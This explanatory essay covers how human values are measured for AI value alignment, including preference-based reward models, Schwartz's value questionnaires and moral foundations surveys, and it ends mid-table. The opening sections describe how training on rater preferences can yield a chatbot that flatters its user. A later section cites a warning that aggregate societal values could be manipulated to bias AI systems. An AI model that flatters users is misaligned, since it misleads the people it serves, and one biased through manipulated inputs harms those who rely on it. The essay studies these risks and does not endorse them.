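# Measuring human values to guide the design of trustworthy AI

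## What counts as a value and what measuring one involves

Measuring human values means finding out what people regard as important in life, and how important, by questionnaire, experiment, observation or public consultation. Psychologists and survey researchers have done this for decades to explain how people behave and how societies differ. Designers of AI systems have a more practical aim, which is to make a system act in ways that its users and the other people it affects can accept. Researchers call this work value alignment, and it requires some account of what people value.

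Several steps separate a person's answer on a form from an AI system's behaviour, and each relies on an assumption that may be false. The first assumption is that the answer expresses a value.

### Values, preferences, attitudes, norms and moral judgements

Suppose Anna has written a short story and asks a chatbot for its opinion. The chatbot offers two replies, one that praises the story warmly and one that points out that the ending does not work. Anna picks the praise. Yet when a researcher asks what matters most to her in life, she puts honesty near the top. She has lived by it too, telling the buyer about the damp when she sold her flat. But among her friends, nobody tells a beginner to her face that her work is weak.

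Honesty is one of Anna's values. A value is a lasting view of what is important that guides a person's choices across many situations. When she picks the flattering reply, she expresses a preference, which is the choice of one option over another in a given comparison. An attitude is a favourable or unfavourable view of a particular thing, as when Anna likes this chatbot and dislikes its rivals. Her friends' tact is a norm. Dönmez and Falenska (2026), in *Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment*, describe norms as expectations about conduct that belong to a role or setting and that people maintain by teaching and sanctioning one another. Anna may follow the norm without agreeing with it. If she hears that a publisher praises bad manuscripts to sell printing packages to their writers, she will think this wrong. That is a moral judgement, a verdict that an act, rule or person is right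 or wrong, good or bad. Dönmez and Falenska hold that moral judgements bind more strongly than many everyday norms, and that people blame or exclude one another over them.

These things influence one another. Values shape preferences but do not fix them, because several values and wishes bear on any one choice. Anna, for example, wanted encouragement that evening. A designer who recorded only her choice would build an AI that flatters her. Recording only her ranking of values might instead produce an AI so blunt that her whole circle would find it rude. She would quite possibly have most liked an honest reply, gently put, but the comparison could not show this because neither reply was like that, and a comparison can only reveal a preference among the options it includes.

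### Construct, reliability and validity

Nobody can directly observe how much Anna values honesty. Researchers call something unobservable like this a construct, and they try to measure it with an instrument, typically a set of questions. The simplest instrument is a single question, such as "How important is it to you to tell the truth, from 1 to 10?" Suppose Anna answers 9 in both March and April, while her neighbour answers 4 in March and 8 in April, although nothing relevant in his life has changed. Reliability is the degree to which an instrument gives the same result when nothing relevant has changed. If many people answer as the neighbour does, the question has low reliability.

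Even if everyone answers as steadily as Anna, the question may still fail, because people who care a good deal about looking honest will also give high numbers every month. Validity is the degree to which an instrument measures the construct it is meant to measure. A bathroom scale that always shows three kilos too many is reliable, but its readings are wrong. An instrument can hardly be valid without being reliable, because scores that are mostly noise cannot track anything. Comparing two groups also requires measurement invariance, which means that the questionnaire works the same way in both.

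*Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence* (Everett, Claessens and colleagues, 2026) separates three constructs: perceived trustworthiness (what a person believes about the system's qualities), trust (an attitude, the willingness to rely on it) and trusting behaviour (actually relying on it). Many questionnaires combine constructs by summing answers to questions such as "Do you trust ChatGPT?" and "Is ChatGPT reliable?" into one score. However, reported trust and behaviour can differ. Everett and colleagues cite a cross-cultural study, so far only a preprint, in which people reported less trust in AI moral advisers than in human ones but revised their own judgements about equally after advice from either. Whether the questionnaire or the behaviour is the valid measure depends on what researchers want to know, which they have to decide before collecting data.

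### What "trustworthy" leaves open

Everett and colleagues also distinguish between a system that people perceive as trustworthy and one that deserves trust. A system can have either quality without the other, so a high trust score is poor evidence that it deserves trust. The best-known official attempt to define what makes AI deserve trust is the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), written by a High-Level Expert Group on AI, which received more than 500 comments on its draft. The group defines trustworthy AI as lawful, ethical and robust, both technically and socially. It sets out seven requirements: human agency and oversight; technical robustness and safety; privacy and data governance; transparency; diversity, non-discrimination and fairness; societal and environmental well-being; and accountability. In 2020 the group added a checklist that developers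 can use to assess their own systems.

The requirements rest on broader ethical principles, including respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm and fairness, which can conflict. *Ethics Guidelines for AI*, a brief on the document by the think tank cep, gives the example of facial recognition, which can prevent harm by reducing crime but limits privacy and individual liberty. The expert group advised acknowledging such trade-offs and resolving them through "reasoned reflection", with the sole proviso that nobody may balance human dignity against other rights. This advice is sensible, but two careful people can follow it and reach opposite decisions.

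Even a single principle, such as fairness, may leave the choice open. Suppose a bank uses a model to decide on loans, and that 60 of 100 applicants in group A would repay, and 30 of 100 in group B. A model that predicted perfectly would approve 60 people in A and 30 in B. It would make no errors in either group, which meets one definition of fairness, but it would approve A at twice the rate of B, which violates another. To approve both groups at an equal rate of 45 in 100, the bank would have to turn down 15 people in A who would repay and lend to 15 in B who would not. AlgorithmWatch argued from such trade-offs that "getting rid of bias" is not a feasible goal, in *'Trustworthy AI' is not an appropriate framework*, its response to the draft guidelines. Policymakers have to choose which biases to accept, and AlgorithmWatch wanted those choices to be reasoned and, if possible, to have public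 legitimacy.

Designers hope to measure how the people concerned weigh equal approval against accurate approval, so that they can base the choice on something other than their own taste.

### How ratings and rules reach a language model

A language model is an AI system, such as the one behind a chatbot, that produces text after training on a great deal of it. Developers first train the model to predict how a piece of text continues, but doing this well does not make it helpful or safe. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Smart, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) describes the next stage as turning people's choices into a score. Developers show raters two replies to the same prompt and ask which is better. They use many such ratings to fit a reward model, which assigns a number to any reply, and then adjust the language model so that its replies score higher. This is called reinforcement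 learning from human feedback. A variant, direct preference optimisation, uses the same kind of paired choices without a separate reward model. Developers can also use written rules. They draft a behaviour specification, a document of rules and principles that some of them call a constitution, and have a model criticise and rewrite replies to fit it better, or pick whichever of two replies fits it better. They then train the language model on the results, either instead of human ratings or alongside them.

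A common form of the reward model, the Bradley–Terry model, links scores to choices by a simple formula. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two replies, then the probability that a rater picks A is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A))).

Suppose 70 of 100 raters choose as Anna did. The flattering reply then scores about 0.85 higher than the critical one, since ln(70/30) ≈ 0.85. Training uses only this difference, so the result is the same whether the 70 wanted comfort, thought the criticism was mistaken or were in a hurry, and even if many of them value honesty highly.

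### Three decisions between answers and design

Seth Baum, a researcher on catastrophic risk, argues in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence* (2020) that designers of AI systems that act on a society's combined ethical views must make three decisions. They must decide whose values count (standing), how to identify those values (measurement), and how to combine them into one result that can guide the system (aggregation).

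Baum's main example is self-driving cars. A car can travel faster, which suits the people in it, or use less energy, which suits nearly everyone else. Baum cites a finding that energy use per mile varied by 13% depending on how the car was programmed. If the car learns its driving style from its occupants, the designer has given standing only to them.

The method used to measure values can affect the result even when only one person's values count. Baum imagines an environmentalist who drives fast. A designer who records her driving will build a fast car, while one who asks her how she ought to drive will build an efficient one. Both methods are easy to carry out, and either could arguably reveal her true view. Baum also cites a review of 41 studies of time preference, the degree to which people value a gain less because it comes later. The annual discount rates in those studies ranged from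 −6%, at which later gains are worth more than present ones, to infinity, at which future gains are worth nothing. Some of this spread arose because the studies concerned different goods, such as money and health, but much of it appears to come from differences in method.

Aggregation can also reverse a result. If 60% of people lean slightly one way and 10% feel strongly the other way, a rule that counts people and a rule that weighs intensity may produce different results. The second rule also requires researchers to compare how strongly different people feel.

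Even if a system works out for itself whom to ask and how, Baum argues, somebody has already chosen where that process starts. Women in the United States, for example, first gained the vote because men, who already had it, voted to give it to them. The argument seems right, and it means that measuring public values does not relieve a designer of ethical choices. It does not show that those choices always matter. A designer can try several methods of measurement and several rules of aggregation and see whether they lead to the same behaviour. The choice among them matters little if they do, but it matters a great deal when discount rates are as scattered as those above. Baum (2024), in *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, later raised a security problem, warning that people could manipulate a society's aggregate values to bias the systems that draw on them.

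### What alignment researchers have taken values to be

Smart and colleagues, a group from Google, UCLA and elsewhere, reviewed the literature to see how far the people who build and study these systems attend to such distinctions. They started from four landmark papers on training models with human feedback, each with more than 1,000 citations, and collected 576 papers from 2016 to 2024 that cite them. They sorted these by number of citations, discarded papers that used the term "value alignment" only in passing, and kept 94.

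Two of the co-authors read each paper and filled in a 13-question form. The questions included whether the paper defines or describes value, whether it treats values as preferences revealed by behaviour or as principles, whether it treats them as measurable, and whether it identifies whose values it discusses. Most questions offered two opposed answers and a third for papers that gave no clear indication.

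Smart and colleagues found that 79% of the papers neither defined nor described what they meant by values, while 90% treated values as measurable. Preferences stood in for values in 82% of the papers, and only 9% worked from principles. About 91% did not say which group of people the system should follow. Only 29 of the 94 papers gave the number of raters, which was usually below 100. A growing number of researchers had also replaced human raters with other language models or simulated people, because they considered humans slow, expensive or unreliable. OpenAI's researchers were franker than most about what ratings capture. They wrote in one of the four starting papers that their procedure fitted the model to the preferences of a specific group, mostly their own labellers and themselves.

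These figures depend on the sample. All four starting papers concern learning from human feedback, so work that cites them will tend to use preferences. A sample that started from papers on moral philosophy or public consultation would surely have given a figure lower than 82%. The sample also ends in 2024, so it misses much of the recent work on behaviour specifications.

The reliability of the form is also uncertain. Smart and colleagues put overall agreement between annotators at around 85%, but the 15 rows of their table average about 70%, and annotators agreed only 51% of the time on whether a paper treats values as fixed or changing. They agreed 75.1% of the time on whether a paper defines value, but two annotators who each answered "no" at random 79% of the time would agree on about 67% of papers. Cohen's kappa, a statistic that subtracts chance agreement and runs from 0 at chance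 to 1 at perfect agreement, is 0.22 for this question. Kappa can be misleadingly low when one answer dominates, and an alternative index that allows for this gives 0.50. Even by that measure, the 79% figure is a rough estimate. The finding on preferences has better support, with agreement of 85.5% and a kappa of 0.47.

A review by Dönmez and Falenska, which had a different starting point, gives a partial check. They searched the abstracts of a large archive of language-processing research from 2022 to 2025 by keyword and ended with 281 papers on the social side of alignment. Their annotators labelled each paper with the behaviour it aimed at, and the most frequent label was "underspecified". They placed 75 papers under a heading for work that treats alignment as optimising preferences. This is a much smaller share than 82%, but they were sorting papers by main theme, while Smart and colleagues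 were looking for an assumption that may run through papers on any theme. The annotators worked from titles and abstracts, so some of the vagueness may belong to the abstracts alone. But Dönmez and Falenska also closely read the papers that deal most directly with values, morals and culture, along with selected others, and again found that researchers often left the underlying concept unstated or confused it with the behaviour they wanted from the system.

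## Measuring what people rank as important in life

Psychologists usually measure values by giving people a list and asking how much each entry matters to them. Milton Rokeach, an American social psychologist, published an influential version in 1973. His survey has two lists of 18 values. One contains goals that a person might live for, such as freedom, salvation or a comfortable life, and the other contains ways of behaving, such as honesty, ambition and obedience. Respondents rank each list in order of importance. This makes them choose between values, but they cannot say that two matter equally, and the ranks do not show how much more one value matters than the next. Rokeach had also cut his lists down from several hundred candidates by criteria that critics thought inadequate, and another psychologist might well have chosen different values.

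### Schwartz's circle

Shalom Schwartz, a psychologist at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, wanted a principle that would explain how values relate to one another. In his theory, values differ in the motives behind them. He named ten values in 1992. In *Refining the Theory of Basic Individual Values* (2012), Schwartz, Cieciuch and colleagues divided six of the ten into narrower values and added face and humility, for a total of nineteen. They tested the new division on 6,059 people in ten countries.

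| Higher-order group | Value and the motive behind it | Narrower values since 2012 |
|---|---|---|
| Openness to change | Self-direction: independent thought and action | Thought; action |
| Openness to change | Stimulation: excitement, novelty and challenge | Not divided |
| Border of openness to change and self-enhancement | Hedonism: pleasure for oneself | Not divided |
| Self-enhancement | Achievement: success by social standards | Not divided |
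| Self-enhancement | Power: control over people and resources | Dominance (over people); resources |
| Border of self-enhancement and conservation | Face: keeping up one's public image and avoiding humiliation | New in 2012 |
| Conservation | Security: safety and stability | Personal; societal |
| Conservation | Tradition: keeping up cultural, family or religious customs | Not divided |
| Conservation | Conformity: not upsetting others or breaking social expectations | Rules; interpersonal |
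| Border of conservation and self-transcendence | Humility: recognising one's insignificance in the larger scheme of things | New in 2012 |
| Self-transcendence | Universalism: the welfare of all people and of nature | Concern (equality and justice); tolerance; nature |
| Self-transcendence | Benevolence: the welfare of people one is close to | Caring; dependability |

Schwartz arranges the values in a circle, where each motive blends into the next. The four groups go round the circle in the order of the table, with the last next to the first. A single act can serve neighbouring values but usually not opposite ones. Someone who takes a job with a start-up abroad gains novelty and independence, which are neighbours, but gives up some security, which is opposite them. Openness to change is therefore opposite conservation, and self-enhancement is opposite self-transcendence. The conflict arises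 within a single act, so a person can still pursue opposite values through separate acts, such as saving carefully for a pension and going climbing at weekends.

The circle also makes the theory easier to test than a list of values would. For example, if people who prize stimulation are more likely to travel alone, then people who prize self-direction should also be somewhat more likely to, and people who prize security should be less likely.

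### From 57 portraits to a profile

In Schwartz's first questionnaire, people rated 57 abstract values as guiding principles in their lives. Adolescents and people with less schooling found this hard, so he replaced the abstract words with short portraits of people. The current version, the revised Portrait Values Questionnaire, has 57 portraits, such as "It is important to her to care for nature" (quoted in Hanel, Litzellachner and Maio, 2018, *An Empirical Comparison of Human Value Models*).

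The respondent reads about a person of her own gender and marks how similar that person is to her, from 1 (not like me at all) through 2 (not like me), 3 (a little like me), 4 (moderately like me) and 5 (like me) to 6 (very much like me). Schwartz made four of the six answers express some similarity because people tend to think it desirable to find values important, so their answers cluster near the upper end, where finer distinctions are useful. The word "value" never appears. The respondent compares the other person with herself because she knows only what that person finds important. If she started from herself, many other traits might come to mind.

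Each of the nineteen values has three portraits, and the researcher averages a person's answers to them to get a score for that value. If Anna, from the previous section, whose short story a chatbot praised, answers 5, 5 and 6 to the portraits for benevolence-caring, she scores 5.3 on it. For a broader value, the researcher averages the answers to all its portraits.

The last step is centring. The researcher subtracts the respondent's average over all 57 portraits from each of her scores. Suppose, in figures chosen for easy subtraction, that Anna's overall average is 4.2 and that she scores 5.3 on benevolence, 3.9 on achievement and 4.6 on security. Her centred scores are

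- benevolence: 5.3 − 4.2 = +1.1
- achievement: 3.9 − 4.2 = −0.3
- security: 4.6 − 4.2 = +0.4.

Benevolence matters more to Anna than most things in the questionnaire, and achievement matters a little less than most. Her 3.9 for achievement is very close to "moderately like me", so the minus sign does not mean that she rejects it.

Centring removes the effect of people's habits in using a rating scale. Anna's brother dislikes strong words and rarely gives a rating above 4. His average is 3.0, and he scores 4.1 on benevolence, 2.7 on achievement and 3.4 on security. Each raw score is 1.2 lower than Anna's, but their centred scores are the same. If the two differ only in how they fill in forms, the centred scores are the right ones to compare. *Personality Traits and Personal Values* (2015), a meta-analysis (a study that pools the results of earlier studies), advises researchers to control for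 such habits when they study values.

But the brother may care less than Anna about all these things. Centring removes that difference along with the scoring habit, and we can't tell from the answers which of the two explains his lower scores. Centred scores also depend on one another, because a person's nineteen centred scores always add to zero. If Anna came to care more about ten of the values and raised her score on each by a full point, her average would rise by 10/19, or about 0.53. Her centred scores on the other nine would then each fall by 0.53, although she cared about them exactly as much as before. Centred scores are therefore useful for predicting what a person would give up when two values conflict, but they are a poor guide to whether something matters enough to her to be worth protecting. To judge that, a designer would need at least the raw scores as well.

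### Results from 49 cultural groups

The largest test of the current questionnaire comes from Schwartz and Cieciuch (2021), in *Measuring the Refined Theory of Individual Values in 49 Cultural Groups*, who analysed answers from 53,472 people in 32 language versions. They estimated reliability by Cronbach's alpha, which treats the portraits for one value as repeated attempts at the same measurement and gauges how well the answers agree. In its simplest form,

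α = k·r / (1 + (k − 1)·r),

where k is the number of portraits and r is the average correlation between the answers to them. (A correlation is 0 when two things are unrelated and 1 when they rise and fall together perfectly.)

Across the nineteen values, alpha averaged 0.70, which implies a correlation of about 0.44 between the three portraits that measure a value. For 15 of the values, alpha exceeded 0.60 in at least 41 of the 49 groups. Schwartz and Cieciuch set this modest standard because the scales are so short. Achievement reached it in 27 groups, personal security in 16 and humility in only 4. Humility's alpha averaged 0.47, which implies a correlation of about 0.23 between its portraits and means that roughly half the variation in humility scores is noise. Schwartz and Cieciuch suggest that any index of humility may be inherently unreliable, because the value combines restraining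 oneself with putting others first. Either way, one person's humility score is too unreliable for a designer to use.

Alpha was much higher for the four higher-order groups, averaging 0.84 and exceeding 0.70 for all of them in every cultural group. Part of the improvement comes from having more portraits. Conservation and self-transcendence have 18 each in this study, and 18 portraits that correlated no better than the three for humility would also give an alpha of 0.84. So a high alpha for a broad group does not show that its portraits all measure one thing. Schwartz would not expect them to, since each group covers several neighboring values on the circle.

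To test the circle, Schwartz and Cieciuch used a program that places values on a flat map, putting two values close together when the same people tend to give both a high priority. With all 49 groups pooled, the nineteen values came out in exactly the predicted order. Luck does not explain the match, because there are about three quadrillion ways to order nineteen things round a circle. However, Schwartz had already revised both the theory and the questionnaire several times in light of earlier data, so the prediction was not blind.

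Schwartz and Cieciuch compared each group's own map with the pooled one. All 49 matched well on the dimension that separates personal from social concerns. On the dimension that separates growth from self-protection, 40 matched well, and Ecuador, Ghana and the Philippines clearly did not. The match on this second dimension tended to be better in more developed societies. Achievement and the two power values were also hard to tell apart in many places. The statistical model that separates them met all the usual standards in only 22 groups. The researchers got it to fit in the rest by adjusting it after seeing where it failed, which is much weaker evidence than a fit at the first attempt. They speculate that people distinguish less among kinds of self-interest where life is precarious.

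Schwartz was testing his own instrument here, so results from other teams are valuable. In *The Theory of Individual Values in the Chinese Population*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) gave the Chinese version to 9,590 people aged 11 to 60 and found that it measured all nineteen values and the four groups consistently.

Priorities were fairly similar across the 49 groups. The median centred score was +0.79 for benevolence-caring and +0.73 for benevolence-dependability, with self-direction and universalism-concern next. Tradition scored −0.72, and the two power values came last at −1.33 and −1.40. Most samples consisted of people who were easy to recruit, so these figures do not represent whole nations, and Schwartz and Cieciuch warn against comparing the groups' averages.

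Some of a respondent's scores depend on how researchers group the values. Schwartz and Cieciuch count face as part of conservation and humility as part of self-transcendence. A Polish study, *Personal Values and Psychological Well-Being Among Emerging Adults*, puts face under self-enhancement and humility under conservation. Someone who scores 5 on face and 3 on humility would therefore score a third of a point lower on conservation under the Polish study's grouping than under Schwartz and Cieciuch's.

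### Value scores and behaviour

A questionnaire can be reliable and well structured but still reveal little about how people live. *Values and Behavior* (Bardi and Schwartz, 2003) reports three studies of whether people's values correlate with the everyday behaviours that express them. The correlations were strong for stimulation and tradition, moderate for hedonism, power, universalism and self-direction, and marginal for security, conformity, achievement and benevolence.

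Benevolence is in the last group even though it tops the ranking in most places. Norms probably explain much of this. Most people help a sick friend whether they rank benevolence first or fifth, because everyone around them expects it. Hardly anyone expects a person to go skydiving, so those who do it are mostly people who want excitement. If this is right, the benevolence scores may be accurate despite the weak link, but they are of little use for predicting who will behave more kindly.

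Suppose that a value correlates at 0.3 with some behaviour and that both follow a bell curve. Someone who is above average on the value then has about a 60% chance of being above average on the behaviour, compared with 50% if the two were unrelated. With a stronger correlation of 0.6, the chance is about 70%. Links of this size can matter a great deal in a population of millions, but they leave a lot of room for error in predicting what a single user will do, which is a reason for caution about adapting chatbots to people's value profiles.

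Predictions of behaviour should improve when researchers consider more than one value at a time. *Behavioral Signatures of Values in Everyday Behavior in Retrospective and Real-Time Self-Reports* describes earlier studies in which behaviours formed much the same circle as the values they express. Whether Anna spends Saturday helping a friend move house or working an extra shift depends on how much benevolence matters to her relative to achievement. Her centred scores of +1.1 for benevolence and −0.3 for achievement suggest that she will help the friend.

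*Social Construction of the Value–Behavior Relation* describes an experiment in which people read about hypothetical situations, each with two possible actions that expressed different values. The participants' values were related to how attractive they found each action and to which one they chose. Once the researchers controlled for attractiveness, values had no further effect on the choice. This suggests that values influence behavior by changing how attractive people find each option, which can differ considerably from one setting to another. Sagiv and Roccas, in *How Do Values Affect Behavior?*, observe that researchers still know relatively little about the processes involved.

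Value questionnaires measure something that personality tests miss. *Personality Traits and Personal Values* compared traits with values and found that the relationships between them were generally not large. For example, a sociable person may or may not think excitement is important.

### Self-flattery

The most obvious objection is that people describe themselves as better than they are. In *Personal values in human life*, Sagiv, Roccas and colleagues (2017) acknowledge that values reflect what people think and say about themselves, and that both researchers and laypeople sometimes have doubts for this reason. The ranking from the 49 groups doesn't remove these doubts, because we would expect kindness at the top and power at the bottom if everybody were trying to make a good impression.

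Defenders can point out that the respondent never has to declare that she is kind, only that a described person resembles her, and that the lopsided scale spreads out the favourable answers. Centring also helps if she flatters herself equally on every item. If Anna adds half a point to every answer, her centred scores do not change. Centring hardly helps if she flatters herself selectively. If she adds a full point to each of the six benevolence portraits and leaves the other 51 alone, her overall average rises by only about 0.1, so her centred benevolence score goes up by about 0.9.

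Self-flattery does less harm to some uses of people's answers than to others. If everyone exaggerates benevolence by the same amount, the ranking is wrong, but the differences between people stay the same, and researchers relate those differences to behaviour. The links that Bardi and Schwartz found between behaviour and the values of stimulation and tradition would be hard to explain if people answered only to look good. However, when people also report their own behaviour, they can flatter themselves in both sets of answers, which can make a link look stronger than it is. Observed behaviour, or reports from people who know the respondent, would be more convincing.

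An answer that conflicts with a person's conduct may still be true. A man who says that caring for others is important to him but seldom visits his mother may be lying. He may equally be reporting a standard that he holds but fails to meet, in which case the questionnaire has measured his value correctly. This defence is fair, but using it to explain every mismatch between answers and conduct makes the scores impossible to refute.

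### A fixed list and what it leaves out

Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Psycho-Lexical Approach for Constructing Value Systems in Large Language Models*, object that lists of values based on a theory reflect the theorist's own views, cover too little and adapt badly to new values or particular contexts. An older alternative starts from language, on the assumption that people coin words for whatever matters to them. Researchers collect value words from dictionaries, remove the rare and redundant ones, have people rate themselves or others on the rest, and then look for statistical clusters in the ratings. Ye and colleagues replace the dictionaries with text and have language models extract the values from it. They used this method to describe the values that language models express, so it does not yet supply a better list for people. It also still depends on judgement, because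 someone has to choose the texts and decide which words are redundant.

Schwartz's defenders can answer that his list is less arbitrary than it looks. If values form a continuous circle, the nineteen values are convenient divisions of it, and a missing value should fall between two already on the list. Face and humility fit this account, because each filled a large gap between two groups on the 2021 map. But a map of answers to 57 portraits cannot reveal a concern that none of the portraits mentions.

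Rokeach's list includes honesty, but none of Schwartz's nineteen values has that name. The closest is probably benevolence-dependability, which concerns being trustworthy within one's own group, but the buyer Anna told about the damp was a stranger. Privacy, one of the European expert group's requirements for trustworthy AI, is not a separate value on Schwartz's list either. Schwartz considered spirituality as an eleventh basic value but dropped it because he did not find it in all cultures. This makes sense for a list that researchers can use everywhere, but if a designer's users are mostly devout, the list may leave out what matters most to them.

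Researchers can add questions about values they notice are missing. Nezlek (2024), in *Relationships between personal human values and social value orientation*, added two questions about benevolence towards people in general to a shorter version of the questionnaire, since Schwartz's benevolence covers only people one is close to. Researchers can also use another list, such as the one Hanel and colleagues tested alongside Schwartz's, which has 18 values, including religiosity and belonging. Its six scales were no more reliable than the portraits, with alphas from 0.56 to 0.69 compared with 0.59 to 0.87. The sensible course for a designer is probably to keep the standard portraits, which allow comparison with other studies, and add open questions about what people fear the system might damage.

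### Priorities without a verdict

Schwartz describes values as beliefs about desirable goals, meaning goals that are desirable to the person who holds the value, not necessarily good ones. A member of a criminal gang who would do anything for his friends and family but robs everyone else can truthfully score very high on benevolence. His score would be accurate, but it would not be a reason to help him.

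The scores do not measure people against a moral standard either. Zero on the centred scale is the respondent's own average, so Anna's +1.1 for benevolence shows that she rates it above her average, not that she values it as much as a decent person should. The statistical tests check whether answers agree with one another and fall into the predicted order, and a population of selfish people could pass them. Power ranks last in most groups, but this shows only that people give it a low priority, or say that they do. Anna's profile also does not show what she considers wrong. She may rank tradition low and still think it wrong to mock someone's religion, and a researcher would have to ask her about right and wrong directly to find that out.

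## Measuring the grounds on which people judge right and wrong

Tom, a lawyer, works most weekends because he wants to become a partner in his firm. Achievement is one of his highest priorities, but he does not think a colleague who goes home at five has done anything wrong. He does think it is wrong to bill a client for hours that nobody worked, although he would not list careful billing among his main goals in life. His priorities are what he pursues, while his moral values are the grounds on which he judges people right or wrong, including people who do not share his ambitions. A careers chatbot that confused the two might treat ambition as a duty and criticize a user who asked how to work fewer hours.

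### Five foundations and the first questionnaire

The best-known instrument for measuring moral values comes from moral foundations theory, which the psychologists Jonathan Haidt and Craig Joseph proposed in 2004. They searched evolutionary psychology, cultural psychology and anthropology for concerns that cultures build their moral codes on, and settled on five: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. According to the theory, people everywhere are prepared to react to these concerns quickly and emotionally, but each culture turns them into its own rules. Brahmins in one Indian study, for example, thought it immoral for a son to eat meat or cut his hair in the ten days after his father's death. A questionnaire limited to harm and fairness would miss this judgement, because the son doesn't hurt or cheat anyone.

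The first Moral Foundations Questionnaire appeared in 2011 and has 30 items, with three of each of two types for every foundation. Relevance items ask how much a consideration matters when respondents judge right and wrong, such as whether some people were treated differently from others. Judgement items ask whether they agree with a moral statement, such as that people should avoid disgusting acts even if no one suffers from them. Relevance items require respondents to know how they reach their moral judgements, and they may not know. Judgement items avoid this problem but tie the ground to a particular case. For example, one fairness item is the statement that it is wrong for rich children to inherit a lot of money while poor children inherit nothing. Someone who cares deeply about fairness may still disagree because she thinks parents may give away what they have earned.

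*Morality Beyond the WEIRD* (Atari, Haidt and colleagues, 2023) lists further weaknesses. (WEIRD stands for Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic, as are most people psychologists study.) The five-foundation model repeatedly fitted people's answers worse than conventional standards require. Reliability was often below 0.70, and the care and fairness scales did especially badly outside the West. Relevance items lowered reliability, and some researchers worsened the problem by using only those items. An item about "unnatural" acts was hard to translate for Iranians. A test of a shorter version in 27 countries cast doubt on comparisons between those countries.

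### Splitting fairness in two

Atari and colleagues therefore wrote a new questionnaire and replaced fairness with two foundations, equality and proportionality. They started with 116 statements and cut them to 50 in three rounds of testing with 3,360 people in the United States, India, Iran, Ecuador and China. They then gave those 50 statements to 3,902 people in 19 other countries and kept the best 36. A last study compared the old and new questionnaires on 1,410 people, most of them American. Altogether they tested 8,672 people from 25 populations.

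The new version has no relevance items. Respondents rate how well each statement describes them, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (extremely well), and their score for each foundation is the average of six answers. The reliabilities below are omega values averaged over the 19 countries. Omega is similar to Cronbach's alpha but allows some items to be better indicators than others.

| Foundation | Concern | One of the six items, in paraphrase | Reliability |
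|---|---|---|---|
| Care | Avoiding physical and emotional harm to others | It hurts me to see someone disregard another person's needs | 0.90 |
| Equality | Equal treatment and equal outcomes | We would have a better world if all incomes were the same | 0.89 |
| Proportionality | Rewards that match merit or contribution | Harder workers should end up richer | 0.83 |
| Loyalty | Cooperating with one's own group and competing with others | Children should learn loyalty to their country | 0.89 |
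| Authority | Deference to legitimate authority and tradition | Obeying one's parents is an important virtue | 0.86 |
| Purity | Avoiding bodily and spiritual contamination | Chastity is an important virtue | 0.82 |

The lowest figure in any country was 0.73, for purity in Japan, and the highest was 0.95, for equality in Switzerland. Among the 1,410 people who took both versions, alpha for care rose from 0.70 to 0.89. Fairness had an alpha of 0.67 in the earlier version, compared with 0.87 for equality and 0.78 for proportionality in the newer one. The other three scales were already reliable and improved little or not at all. Some of the gain for care probably comes from repetition, because one item calls compassion for people who suffer a crucial virtue and another calls caring for people who have suffered an important one. Hardly anybody would accept one and reject the other, so including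 both raises reliability without covering more of what care means.

There is good reason to split fairness into equality and proportionality. The correlation between the two scores averaged only 0.21 over the 19 countries, ranging from −0.04 in Belgium to 0.47 in the United Arab Emirates. It would be strongly negative if they were opposite ends of one scale, and strongly positive if they were the same thing. The old fairness score correlated more with the new care score (0.45) than with equality (0.33) or proportionality (0.20), so a high score could reflect concern for any of the three.

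The split matters for decisions like the one facing the bank in the first section, which could approve two groups at the same rate or approve the people who would repay. The first policy reflects something like equality, and the second is closer to proportionality. Someone with a high score on the old fairness scale might favour either policy, and the new equality scale would not show which. Its definition covers equal treatment, but all six of its items concern how people share money, rewards or resources. A respondent can reject equal incomes and still insist that a bank treat both groups alike.

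Atari and colleagues predicted 18 relationships with other measures and found 17 of them. Care correlated at 0.63 with empathic concern, equality at 0.56 with support for redistribution, and purity at 0.72 with religiosity. The new version also explained an average of 37% of the variation in 30 related scores, compared with 30% for the old one. These results are encouraging, but some scales also correlated with measures that should be largely unrelated to them. A preference for rewarding merit correlated at 0.50 with proportionality, as predicted, but also at 0.50 with loyalty and 0.42 with equality. A tendency to agree with statements regardless of their content may explain part of this, since agreeing raises the score on all 36 items.

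In the same data, some moral values overlap with personal priorities much more than others. Authority scores correlated at 0.76 with the importance people gave to tradition, obedience and social order on one of Schwartz's questionnaires, so the two instruments come close to measuring the same thing in this area. Proportionality correlated at only 0.22 with the importance of success. Evidently, many people who want to succeed do not think that the successful deserve more, and many who do think so care less about succeeding themselves.

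The revision also made it harder to separate moral judgements from self-descriptions. Atari and colleagues deliberately included many items about feelings, because the theory holds that moral reactions are quick and emotional. But a person can feel the pain of others keenly without thinking that anybody has a duty to relieve it, or firmly believe in that duty while feeling very little. If a designer wants to know what people would condemn, items that state what everyone ought to do are more useful than items about feelings.

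Political differences give designers a reason to measure all six foundations. In the 19 countries, people on the left tended to score higher on care and equality, and people on the right tended to score higher on the other four. A company that asked only about care and equality would miss grounds that conservatives often use. It would also need to survey people outside online panels. PsyPost's *Decoding morality across cultures* (2024) quotes the researchers' warning that they reached only people educated enough to complete the surveys online.

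### Seven kinds of cooperation

Haidt and his colleagues chose their foundations from a list of candidates and have never claimed the number is final. Curry, Jones Chesters and Van Lissa (2019), in *Mapping morality with a compass*, derive theirs from a single idea, that morality is a collection of solutions to problems of cooperation. They use game theory, which studies situations where each party's result depends on what the others do, to distinguish seven kinds of cooperation, and they expect each kind to produce its own moral domain.

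| Domain | Problem that people solve by cooperating | Approved | Condemned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Family | Sharing resources with relatives | Caring for kin | Neglect, incest |
| Group | Coordinating for mutual benefit | Loyalty, solidarity | Betrayal |
| Reciprocity | Stopping people who take benefits without paying the cost | Trustworthiness, forgiveness | Cheating, ingratitude |
| Heroism | Settling a conflict by a show of strength | Bravery, generosity | Cowardice |
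| Deference | Settling a conflict by giving way | Respect, humility | Disrespect |
| Fairness | Dividing something that several people want | Impartiality, compromise | Favouritism |
| Property | Avoiding fights over what someone already holds | Respect for ownership | Theft |

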